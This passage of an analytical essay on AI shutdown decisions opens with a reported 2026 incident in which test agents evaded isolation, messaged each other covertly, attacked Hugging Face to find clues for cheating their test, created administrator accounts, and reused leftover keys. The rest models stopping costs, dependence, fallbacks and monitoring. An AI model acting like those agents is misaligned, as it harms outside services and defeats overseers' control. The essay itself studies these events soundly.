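In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards off. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test worked, so that they could cheat on it.

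The attack wound down in two stages. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know why. Activity dropped considerably, although the remaining agents still had working credentials. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out. One agent misread the resulting error as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

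That ended the flow of new damage to Hugging Face, but the company still had to deal with what the agents had left behind. It removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports, citing a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Staff had trouble telling malicious code from the test material the agents had scattered, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure of.

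One of the post-mortem's writers defends this approach in SANS's *SEC536*, arguing that investigators might otherwise be reconstructing an attack path that was partly hallucinated. The size of the clean-up therefore depended on how much the staff could rule out, as well as on how much damage the agents had done. Staff have less to rebuild after a shutdown if they have good records of what the system did.

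At OpenAI, keys and code left over from the agents' earlier activity led to new harm a week after most of the original agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test came across this material and, OpenAI reports, used it to regain administrator access to part of its research systems. Switching off the original agents could not have prevented this, but deleting the material and replacing the keys would have.

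Something similar had happened earlier in the month. On 5 July OpenAI took an internal service offline after agents had gained control of it, and replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages the agents had been leaving for each other. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages on the same kind of service. The process started again because many of the tasks were still impossible to solve honestly and the agents still shared a service.

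The response from 20 July onwards dealt with much more of the process. OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down work on the whole family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too. It also halted models derived from the one that had done most of the damage. If a company can miss a version of a model on its own computers for six days, it cannot expect to find every copy of published weights.

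Other companies also had to clean up. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and said it was still notifying service owners. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July but not the repairs, so most of what is known about the clean-up comes from the companies that did it.

### Whether a stop is still worth making

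A late shutdown may make little difference if harm can go on surfacing or spreading after the system is off. Suppose other bodies had been copying the benefits checker's false records since the first month, at the same rates as before. Without a shutdown, there would be about 593,000 false records by month 60, or roughly ten for each person penalised.

| Stop at month | False records at month 60 | Share prevented | Share prevented if nothing spreads |
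|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 83% | 95% |
| 12 | 313,000 | 47% | 80% |
| 30 | 509,000 | 14% | 50% |
| 48 | 576,000 | 3% | 20% |

Stopping the system at month 48 prevents almost none of the false records, but stopping it at month 3 still prevents five sixths of them. The earliest errors do the most damage because they have the longest time to multiply. Spreading harm is therefore a reason to stop a system sooner rather than leave it running.

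The checker adds h records a month and copying adds r × S, so the checker adds more until the stock, S, reaches h/r, which is 10,000 records here. That takes about eight months. Before then, switching off the checker removes more than half of the inflow. Afterwards copying adds more than the checker, so an agency that has to choose where to send its staff first should send them to the copies.

If staff correct records faster than others copy them, the source matters most, no matter how late it is stopped. With copying at 10% a month and correction at 12%, an average wrong record leads to 0.83 copies, which lead to 0.69 more, for an eventual total of six wrong records including the original. Stopping the checker at month 48 then prevents 12,000 original errors and eventually 60,000 copies of them. If the agency instead leaves the checker running, the stock stays near 50,000.

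Even when copying dominates, repairs don't last unless somebody stops the source. Suppose the agency corrected every false record at month 48 but left the checker on and the copying unchecked. A year later there would be 17,600 false records again, whereas there would be none if the agency had also switched off the checker.

OpenAI had a chance to stop much earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in a security test that were using an internal service to leave each other messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. On that day, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, there was far less to clean up outside OpenAI, although in May agents on an unrelated task had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a repository and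 a small web application there. Stopping the test that day might not have been enough, since agents quickly resumed their messages after the repairs of early July. OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests off until it had closed the agents' route to the internet.

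## Dependence and the harm a shutdown causes

In the benefits checker's second month, the agency could switch it off and send the claims back to the caseworkers who handled them before. After four years, many of those caseworkers have left, and payments would stall while the agency hired and trained replacements. The stopping cost C therefore depends on how long the system has been running, which the examples so far have not included.

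Suppose each month of operation adds 500 cases to the harm that an abrupt stop would do. A case here is a correct payment delayed long enough to hurt someone as much as a wrong penalty would. A full stop reduces harm overall only if the harm still preventable exceeds the stopping cost:

h(T − L) > C

If C grows by c cases a month, then C = c × L, and the two sides are equal when:

L = hT / (h + c)

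For the checker, an abrupt stop causes as much harm as it prevents at month 40 (60,000/1,500), when it prevents 20,000 wrong penalties and delays 20,000 payments. At month 48 it prevents 12,000 penalties and delays 24,000 payments, so it causes twice as much harm as it prevents. Each month of hesitation also adds 500 delayed payments to the harm the eventual stop causes.

A gradual shutdown would still be better than leaving the checker on until month 60. Suppose the agency phases it out over six months from month 48, steadily handing claims to newly hired caseworkers. The checker issues about 3,000 more wrong penalties during those months, so the phase-out prevents 9,000 instead of 12,000. But because the caseworkers take over gradually, it delays only 6,000 payments, 3,000 fewer than the number of wrong penalties it prevents.

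The table assumes that a six-month run-down always delays a quarter as many payments as an abrupt stop.

| Stop begins at month | Prevented by abrupt stop | Caused by abrupt stop | Net, abrupt stop | Net, six-month run-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57,000 | 1,500 | 55,500 | 53,600 |
| 12 | 48,000 | 6,000 | 42,000 | 43,500 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
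| 48 | 12,000 | 24,000 | −12,000 | 3,000 |

On these figures, an abrupt stop is better for the first eight months. A run-down is then better until a little past month 50, after which neither prevents more harm than it causes. An abrupt stop can still be better in that middle period if a run-down would cross a threshold. For example, if the appeals service breaks down once 30,000 people have received wrong penalties, a run-down that begins at month 28 causes the breakdown because the total reaches 31,000, while an abrupt stop holds it at 28,000.

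### What to count as a stopping cost

C should exclude money the agency would have kept from wrong penalties, because the agency was not entitled to it. C should include delayed payments, perhaps at a discount, because the harm from a late payment usually ends soon after the money arrives, while the harm from a false accusation may last longer. The delays and the wrong penalties also mostly affect different people. Someone falsely accused could fairly object to staying accused for other people's convenience, and adding up cases does not answer that objection.

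Disruption that would have happened anyway does not count as harm from the shutdown either. The example assumes that by month 60 the agency will have trained enough caseworkers or bought something better. If it has prepared nothing, retiring the checker at month 60 would delay 30,000 payments, and stopping it abruptly at month 48 would bring that disruption forward and make it smaller.

More probably, an unprepared agency would renew the contract. If it kept the checker for ten years instead of five, a stop at month 48 would prevent 72,000 wrong penalties, three times the harm the stop would cause. Dependence therefore affects the harm a shutdown can prevent as well as the harm it causes, because it tends to lengthen the system's life. Officials who say they can't stop a system because everybody relies on it should also say when they expect that reliance to change.

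### How dependence builds

Dependence grows partly through other organisations. Once housing offices look up the checker's results, switching it off interrupts their work too. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as more people adopt AI models and use them for more sensitive tasks. They warn that a shutdown could break the applications customers have built on a model and, in some industries, could lead to deaths.

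Inside the agency, caseworkers who no longer assess claims by hand get out of practice. Managers cut the unused manual process by leaving posts unfilled and closing the old claims office. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists "replacement options" among the things that can keep delegation to AI from becoming a permanent loss of human influence. An agency with no caseworkers can't take decisions back from a machine because it has nowhere else to send the work.

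The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In the stock-and-flow model, the months in which C is small pass before anyone detects the harm. If the wrong penalties come to light only at month 27, an abrupt stop then would delay 13,500 payments.

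The dilemma describes a tendency, and people can weaken both halves of it. Auditing a sample of decisions in the first months reveals some harms, and keeping an alternative in working order slows the growth of C. Collingridge trusted the second approach more. He thought people would often fail to foresee the harm, so they should prefer technologies they can still correct afterwards.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to do without them for four working days. The participants, mostly students, wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, 200 in all. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and some dropped tasks or accepted worse work than usual. They often underestimated how long a job would take unaided. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought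 it would be a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the software. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

The withdrawal also helped participants understand their work better, because they had to reason it through, and they felt more strongly that the results were their own. The study had only ten volunteers, nine of them in their twenties, so it can't show how common any of these effects are. The volunteers also knew the models would be back in four days, so it was sensible to postpone tasks. After a permanent shutdown, those tasks would still need doing, but people would have a reason to relearn how to do them.

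### Skill after the AI is gone

Doctors performing a colonoscopy use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors who had started using such a tool found fewer adenomas when they worked without it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unassisted colonoscopies in which they found an adenoma or a cancer fell from 28.4%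 to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The patients in the two periods differed, but the second group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. However, Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find.

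Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that doctors might have changed their habits instead. For a patient examined the day after a shutdown, a bad habit is as harmful as a lost skill, but doctors can probably correct a habit faster than they can rebuild a skill, so the harm would end sooner.

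*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that came closer to testing a shutdown. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger.

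| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often and two about as often, which looks more like chance than a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the AI in their other examinations, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is removed.

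The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The doctors had also trained without AI and used it for only a limited time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and described that evidence as an early signal. Neither the Norwegian nor the Polish study provides much evidence about doctors who have worked with AI since medical school.

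Withdrawing a useful tool can harm patients even if every doctor keeps the old skills. In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Patients would lose that benefit on the day of the shutdown. If doctors had also lost skill, patients would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the AI. Both losses belong in C, but training can prevent only the loss of skill.

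### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 let researchers measure the effects of a whole country losing access to an AI system. The data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns and allowed it back about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Two groups of economists used activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring or similar countries.

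Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users over the last four working days of March before the ChatGPT ban and the first four after it. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, but the effect then shrank.

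Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 users over a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more. Less experienced programmers gained the most output from having ChatGPT, the reverse of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

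The two studies compared Italy with different countries and measured output differently, so their disagreement may partly come from their methods. It may also reflect timing, since a programmer who loses an assistant on Monday can finish work already under way and may not get stuck until the following week. In that case, measuring over only a few days would underestimate the harm the shutdown causes.

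Early figures can also be too high. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that programmers belonging to an organisation were 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but quickly recovered. The 2024 version superseded it and led with different results.

The ban also affected other work. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an investment firm's summary of related work by the same researchers, reports that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. That figure measures investors' fears about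 the ban, which may be very different from its actual effects.

These findings are not a guide to what a ban would do today. Italy blocked ChatGPT when it was four months old and few people had organised their jobs around it. Rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant stayed available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians got round the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The 6.4% figure therefore measures programmers' loss when one new tool among several became harder to reach.

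### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A much larger withdrawal came in June 2026. Anthropic released two models on 9 June, according to a notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Mythos 5 was very good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards against using that ability for attacks. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

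Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 that evening. A minute later he got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The company had therefore taken a little over four and a half hours to carry out the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) confirms that Opus 4.8 and the other older models remained available.

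The government was worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make the model discover and potentially exploit software flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

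Access returned in steps. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that a group of American organisations received approval on 26 June to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved group.

Most of what is known about the harm a shutdown causes comes from people who wanted the models back. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter from more than a hundred technology and security executives, who complained two days after the withdrawal that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now runs a consultancy, said the halt gave companies less time to find their own weaknesses before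 attackers learned to use such models. These harms are plausible, but nobody quoted in the article quantified them.

The episode is good evidence about stopping a model after three days. On 12 June, customers still had the software, habits and staff they had on 8 June, and the model they had used then was still running. Some security firms had tried Mythos earlier in a limited preview, but even they had had little time to rebuild their work around it. For most people, C was the difference between a new model and a slightly older one for less than three weeks.

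If the same order came after three years, the models that customers used beforehand would probably have been retired, and some of their employees would never have done their jobs without the withdrawn model. Customers would also have built products that worked only with that model. The events of June 2026 don't show how large C would be then. Withdrawing every Claude model at once would have been a harder and more informative test, because some customers had relied on earlier versions for years.

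In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues compared two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that produced toxic messages, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that fabricated information, after three days. The researchers wrote that neither had "accumulated significant downstream dependencies", and they feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that many applications relied on.

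Fable 5 lasted as long as Galactica, but its withdrawal caused far more protest. Anthropic described it as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A model's age is therefore a poor measure of dependence when a company can deliver a new version to all its existing customers at once. A better measure is what those customers can go back to. Fable 5's customers could go back to Opus 4.8, just as ChatGPT's users went back to the previous GPT-4o after the sycophantic update.

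### What takes the system's place

So far the model has assumed that a stop reduces the flow of harm to zero. But claims still need checking after the checker has gone, and caseworkers make mistakes too. Only the difference between the two counts as prevented. If h′ is the flow of harm from whatever replaces the system:

preventable harm = (h − h′)(T − L)

Suppose caseworkers would wrongly penalise 300 people a month. A stop at month 48 would then prevent 8,400 wrong penalties instead of 12,000, and the break-even point for an abrupt stop would move from month 40 to month 35. If the caseworkers would wrongly penalise 1,000 people a month, a stop would prevent no wrong penalties, whenever it happened, and the agency should look for a better replacement first.

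The checker should be compared with the caseworkers as they are now. If years of using it have left them out of practice, their error rate from before it was introduced understates the mistakes they would make without it now. Going by the Polish study, a hospital that switched off its AI and expected doctors to find adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, as they did before it was introduced, might get 22.4%, at least for a while.

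Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that security staff used such abilities every day. If so, an attacker locked out of Fable 5 could switch to another model, and the withdrawal prevented very little. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the argument, and outsiders could not weigh it against the government's unpublished reasons.

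If people can switch to another model in an afternoon, a shutdown does little harm to customers, but it also does little to hinder attackers. A shutdown does the most good when the replacement does the useful work without the harm, as an honest caseworker with accurate records would. Some replacements are worse than the original, however. Gloster warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards workarounds that are harder to see, and the harm done through those workarounds belongs in h′.

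Another weakness of the baseline argument as one company's defence is that every other company can use it too. If five developers offer the same dangerous ability, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. An order covering all five would have a different baseline, a world in which nobody offers the ability, and might prevent a great deal of harm. It would also have a much larger C, because customers would have no similar model to switch to. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. Whether that counts against the standard depends on how much harm those releases would do.

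### Exaggerated costs

The people who know most about C usually run the system and want to keep it, so they have both the means and a reason to exaggerate C. Users can overestimate it too. Kreitmeir and Raschky quote Italian developers who called ChatGPT an essential part of their daily routine and feared for the competitiveness of Italian business. Economists later measured no overall fall in output in the first days and a 6.4% fall over the four weeks.

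The effect of exaggerating C depends on when someone proposes the stop. To make an abrupt stop look harmful, the benefits agency would have to overstate C by a factor of 38 at month 3, 8 at month 12, and only 2 at month 30. Self-interested exaggeration is therefore fairly unlikely to prevent an early stop, but close to the break-even point even an honest mistake can change the decision.

A regulator can check the claim by having the agency switch off the checker in one district for two weeks and count the late payments. The trial would cause some delays, but far fewer than a national stop. The results might still be misleading, because staff who know the checker will soon be back can postpone difficult claims until then, as participants in the Korean study did with their own work. A trial of two or three months would be more reliable.

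Asking for an estimate before launch also helps, because the agency is then seeking approval and has an incentive to say that it could easily go back. If it promises then that caseworkers could take over within a month, and claims at month 48 that they would need a year, it has to explain what changed. The later figure may well be true because the agency let its fallback decay. In that case the harm to claimants still counts, but the agency should answer for having created it.

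Even if an estimate of the harm from an abrupt shutdown is accurate and very high, it settles only whether to shut down abruptly. An operator who presents such an estimate should therefore also have to say how much harm a gradual shutdown would cause and when it could begin.

### Fallbacks and phased bans

A fallback is anything that can do the essential part of the work when the system is off. If the benefits agency's caseworkers kept handling a tenth of claims throughout, they would stay in practice and could train others. Suppose this reduced the growth of C from 500 cases a month to 200. The break-even point would move from month 40 to month 50, and an abrupt stop at month 48 would delay 9,600 payments and prevent 12,000 wrong penalties. The agency could also compare the caseworkers' decisions with the checker's, so it would probably discover the wrong penalties sooner. It would have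 to pay for these caseworkers every month, even if it never needed to stop the checker.

Developers can protect the customers a shutdown would hurt most. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company limits how often people can use a dangerous model but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy firms. In another, the company rejects a similar exemption because attackers might break into the exempt accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and prioritizes helping safety-critical customers switch to weaker systems or human operators. An exemption lowers C but lets part of the flow of harm continue, so it suits cases where the exempt customers are unlikely to cause or enable the harm.

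A fallback doesn't help if it fails along with the system it replaces, as an older checker would if it used the same faulty income records. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback in June 2026 because the order named only two other models. If the order had covered everything Anthropic sold, customers would have needed another supplier. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for shutdowns, which could disrupt their daily operations.

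Governments have faced the same problem with pollutants that industry relied on. Withagen and Toman (1998), in *Accumulative Pollution, "Clean Technology," and Policy Design*, observe that if substitutes exist, policymakers can ban such substances at once or after an adjustment period. They give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and damage the ozone layer. Governments can also subsidise the substitutes to speed up the change. In a similar adjustment period for an AI system, the system would take no new users from the first day, and existing users would have to switch to a substitute by a fixed date.

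A phased shutdown has to finish on schedule. If phasing out the checker from month 48 takes twelve months instead of six, it prevents 6,000 wrong penalties, and if it still delays 6,000 payments, it has no net benefit. An operator who would rather not stop can agree to a phased shutdown and then ask for extensions, so the agency should set a share of claims to hand over each month and publish whether it met that target.

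The agency may not need to treat all claims alike. Suppose people with irregular incomes make only a tenth of the claims but receive half of the wrong penalties. Switching off the checker for them alone at month 48 would prevent 6,000 wrong penalties and delay about 2,400 payments. The net gain of 3,600 cases is slightly more than the run-down achieves, and the agency could make this change the same day.

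## The value of being able to stop, judged in advance

If an agency waits until its benefits checker proves harmful before arranging a way to stop it, it will lose months. It therefore has to decide at launch whether to pay for a stop capability, the standing technical and legal ability to stop the checker. At that point nobody knows whether the checker is harmful. If it is sound, the agency will have paid for a capability it never needed, and might stop a good system by mistake.

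The value of the capability is an average over these outcomes:

expected value = p × q × (harm prevented − C) − (1 − p) × f × C − upkeep

Here p is the chance that the checker is harmful, q is the chance that the agency detects this if it is true, and f is the chance of a false alarm if the checker is harmless. C is the stopping cost. The formula assumes that the agency stops the checker whenever its monitoring raises an alarm.

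Suppose p is 0.1, q is 0.6 and f is 0.05. Suppose also that stopping a harmful checker at month 12 prevents 48,000 wrong penalties, and that stopping any checker then delays 6,000 payments. If 100 agencies each launched such a checker, on average ten would be harmful and the agencies would stop six of those. Each of the six stops would have a net benefit of 42,000 cases, for a total of 252,000. The agencies would also mistakenly stop an average of 4.5 of the 90 harmless checkers, delaying 27,000 payments. The overall net benefit would be 225,000 cases, or 2,250 per agency.

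If the agency values avoiding one wrong penalty at $1,000, it is worth spending up to $2.25 million over the checker's life to maintain the ability to stop it. About 90 of the 100 agencies would never use their switch, so their accounts would show the expense but no benefit.

### Monitoring or a faster switch

| Assumptions | Expected value before upkeep, in cases |
|---|---|
| As above | 2,250 |
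| Stop at month 6 instead of 12 | 2,925 |
| q of 0.8 instead of 0.6 | 3,090 |
| Both improvements | 3,945 |
| f of 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 1,440 |
| p of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 7,350 |
| p of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | −45 |

Each month taken off the stop lag prevents about 112 more cases, and each percentage point added to q at month 12 prevents 42 more. Shortening the lag by a month therefore prevents slightly fewer cases than raising detection by three points. Most of the lag usually passes before anyone starts the shutdown, and cutting the execution of the stop from a day to a minute would prevent only about four more cases. For a slow harm, better monitoring is usually a better investment than a faster shutdown, because it can find harmful checkers that the agency would otherwise miss and find the rest sooner. Fast harms like Knight Capital's are the exception, because they need an automatic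 cut-off.

The ranking also depends on p. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 beats halving the lag only if p is above about 5%. Below that, most stops are mistakes, and the main benefit of stopping early is that a mistaken stop does less damage while few people depend on the checker. Neither comparison includes the cost of making the improvements.

The result depends most on p, the least certain number. Raising p from 1% to 30% moves the result from slightly below zero to more than 7,000, and an agency launching a new kind of system may have little basis for choosing between those figures. The formula is still useful for identifying which disagreements matter. If upkeep is equivalent to 1,000 cases, an official who puts p at 10% and another who puts it at 30% both have reason to buy the capability, so they don't need to agree on p.

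### A stop that can be declined

The −45 in the last row comes from stopping the checker at every alarm. When only 1% of checkers are harmful, about 11% of alarms are genuine. Stopping at an alarm then prevents an expected 5,200 wrong penalties but delays 6,000 payments, so an official who knew these figures would leave the checker running and investigate first. The ability to stop would then be worth 0 rather than −45.

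In general, being able to stop can't lower an agency's expected benefit if the agency is free to decline. If X is the expected net benefit of a stop, given everything the agency knows when it decides, the agency gets X when X is positive and zero otherwise. The capability can still be a bad purchase because of upkeep or mistaken use, including panic, an intruder pressing the switch, and a rule that obliges officials to stop at every alarm.

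Economists worked out the value of such a choice for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year, considered irreversible development when people may later learn more about what they would lose. If they preserve the land now, they can still decide later whether to build on it. Economists call the extra value of keeping this choice option value, or quasi-option value.

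Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Write B₀ for the later benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ for the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. Someone who will learn the truth before choosing can expect E[max(B₀, B₁)], where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. Someone who must choose on today's averages gets max(E[B₀], E[B₁]). The option value is the difference:

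E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]) ≥ 0

The value of being able to stop, judged in advance, can't be negative, because a person who learns the truth can always ignore it and choose as before. Fisher adds that waiting is worth something only if people learn in the meantime, and that what they learn is worth something only if they can still change course.

In the benefits checker example, the value of the switch depends on what the agency learns by month 12. If the agency learned nothing, a stop at month 12 would prevent an expected 4,800 wrong penalties but delay 6,000 payments, so the agency would never use the switch and it would be worthless. If the agency always learned by then whether the checker was harmful, it would stop only harmful checkers, and the switch would be worth 4,200 cases. With the imperfect monitoring in the example, the switch is worth just over half of that.

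The option is also worth more when the harm lasts. If each wrong penalty did twice as much damage because nobody could correct it, and each delayed payment did the same damage as before, the option's value would rise from 2,250 to 5,130.

Keeping the land undeveloped does no damage while people learn, but a running checker may be harming 1,000 people a month. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. An agency that launches the checker everywhere and plans to stop if things go wrong keeps the option to stop, but doesn't protect the people harmed before it learns of the problem. Running the checker on old claims before launch gives some of the same information without penalising anyone.

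Economists have disputed how far the result extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the 1974 papers proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists found cases in which the prospect of learning should not make people commit less at the start. Narain and colleagues argue that these exceptions are rarer than they look. The dispute matters to an agency choosing how many districts to include at launch, but whichever side is right, a free choice to stop can't have negative value.

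Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation. It also cites a survey of 158 people about an Iowa lake, in which the equivalent quantity was more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

### False alarms and quick detection

The formula treats q, f and the lag as separate numbers, but all three depend on how much evidence the agency requires before it acts. If it acts on weaker evidence, it finds more harmful checkers sooner, but it also stops more harmless ones. If lowering the standard of proof raised q to 0.8 and f to 0.2, the value would be 2,280 cases, hardly more than the original 2,250. Raising q by gathering more evidence, with f unchanged, gave 3,090.

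Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. A stream of observations changes at some unknown moment, and the task is to notice soon without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with random numbers whose average shifts after the 500th, by too little to see on a graph. With the alarm threshold set at 2, the paper's method detected the change after 60 more observations. A threshold of 1 would have caught it much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

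There are two standard ways to define the best rule. Albert Shiryaev assumed that people have some idea of how likely the change is at each moment. After every observation, they update the probability that it has already happened, and they raise the alarm when that probability passes a threshold. No other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) doesn't assume this prior knowledge. It limits how often false alarms occur and then minimises the average delay in the worst case.

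The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method is close to the best possible by Lorden's criterion when false alarms are rare. Suppose caseworkers re-examine a random sample of the checker's decisions. Normally 1% are wrong, and after a faulty update 3% are. Each wrong decision adds 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3%/1%, to a running score. Each correct decision subtracts 0.02, because the natural logarithm of 97%/99% is −0.02, but the score never drops below zero. The score stays low in normal operation and drifts upwards after the faulty update until it reaches the threshold that triggers an alarm.

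When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly:

delay ≈ |log α| / D

Here α is the false-alarm rate per observation, and D measures how much the faulty behaviour differs from normal behaviour, which is about 0.013 in the example. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 audited decisions gives a delay of about 700 decisions, or two weeks if caseworkers audit 50 a day. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer, at one per million, lengthens the delay to about 1,050 decisions, or three weeks.

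A stronger signal shortens the delay more. If the update raised the error rate to 5% instead of 3%, the delay would fall from 700 decisions to about 220. An agency can't choose how bad its faults are, but it can track re-examined decisions instead of complaints and audit more of them. If it audited 100 decisions a day, it could find the fault in just over a week with the same number of false alarms per year.

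Like an automatic cut-off, this method misses a fault present since the first day. To find such a fault, the agency has to compare the checker with something else, such as the caseworkers' own error rate. The better tool for this is a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. It compares two fixed hypotheses, "harmless" and "harmful", and ends as soon as the evidence for either is strong enough. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that if the observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

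### The off-switch game

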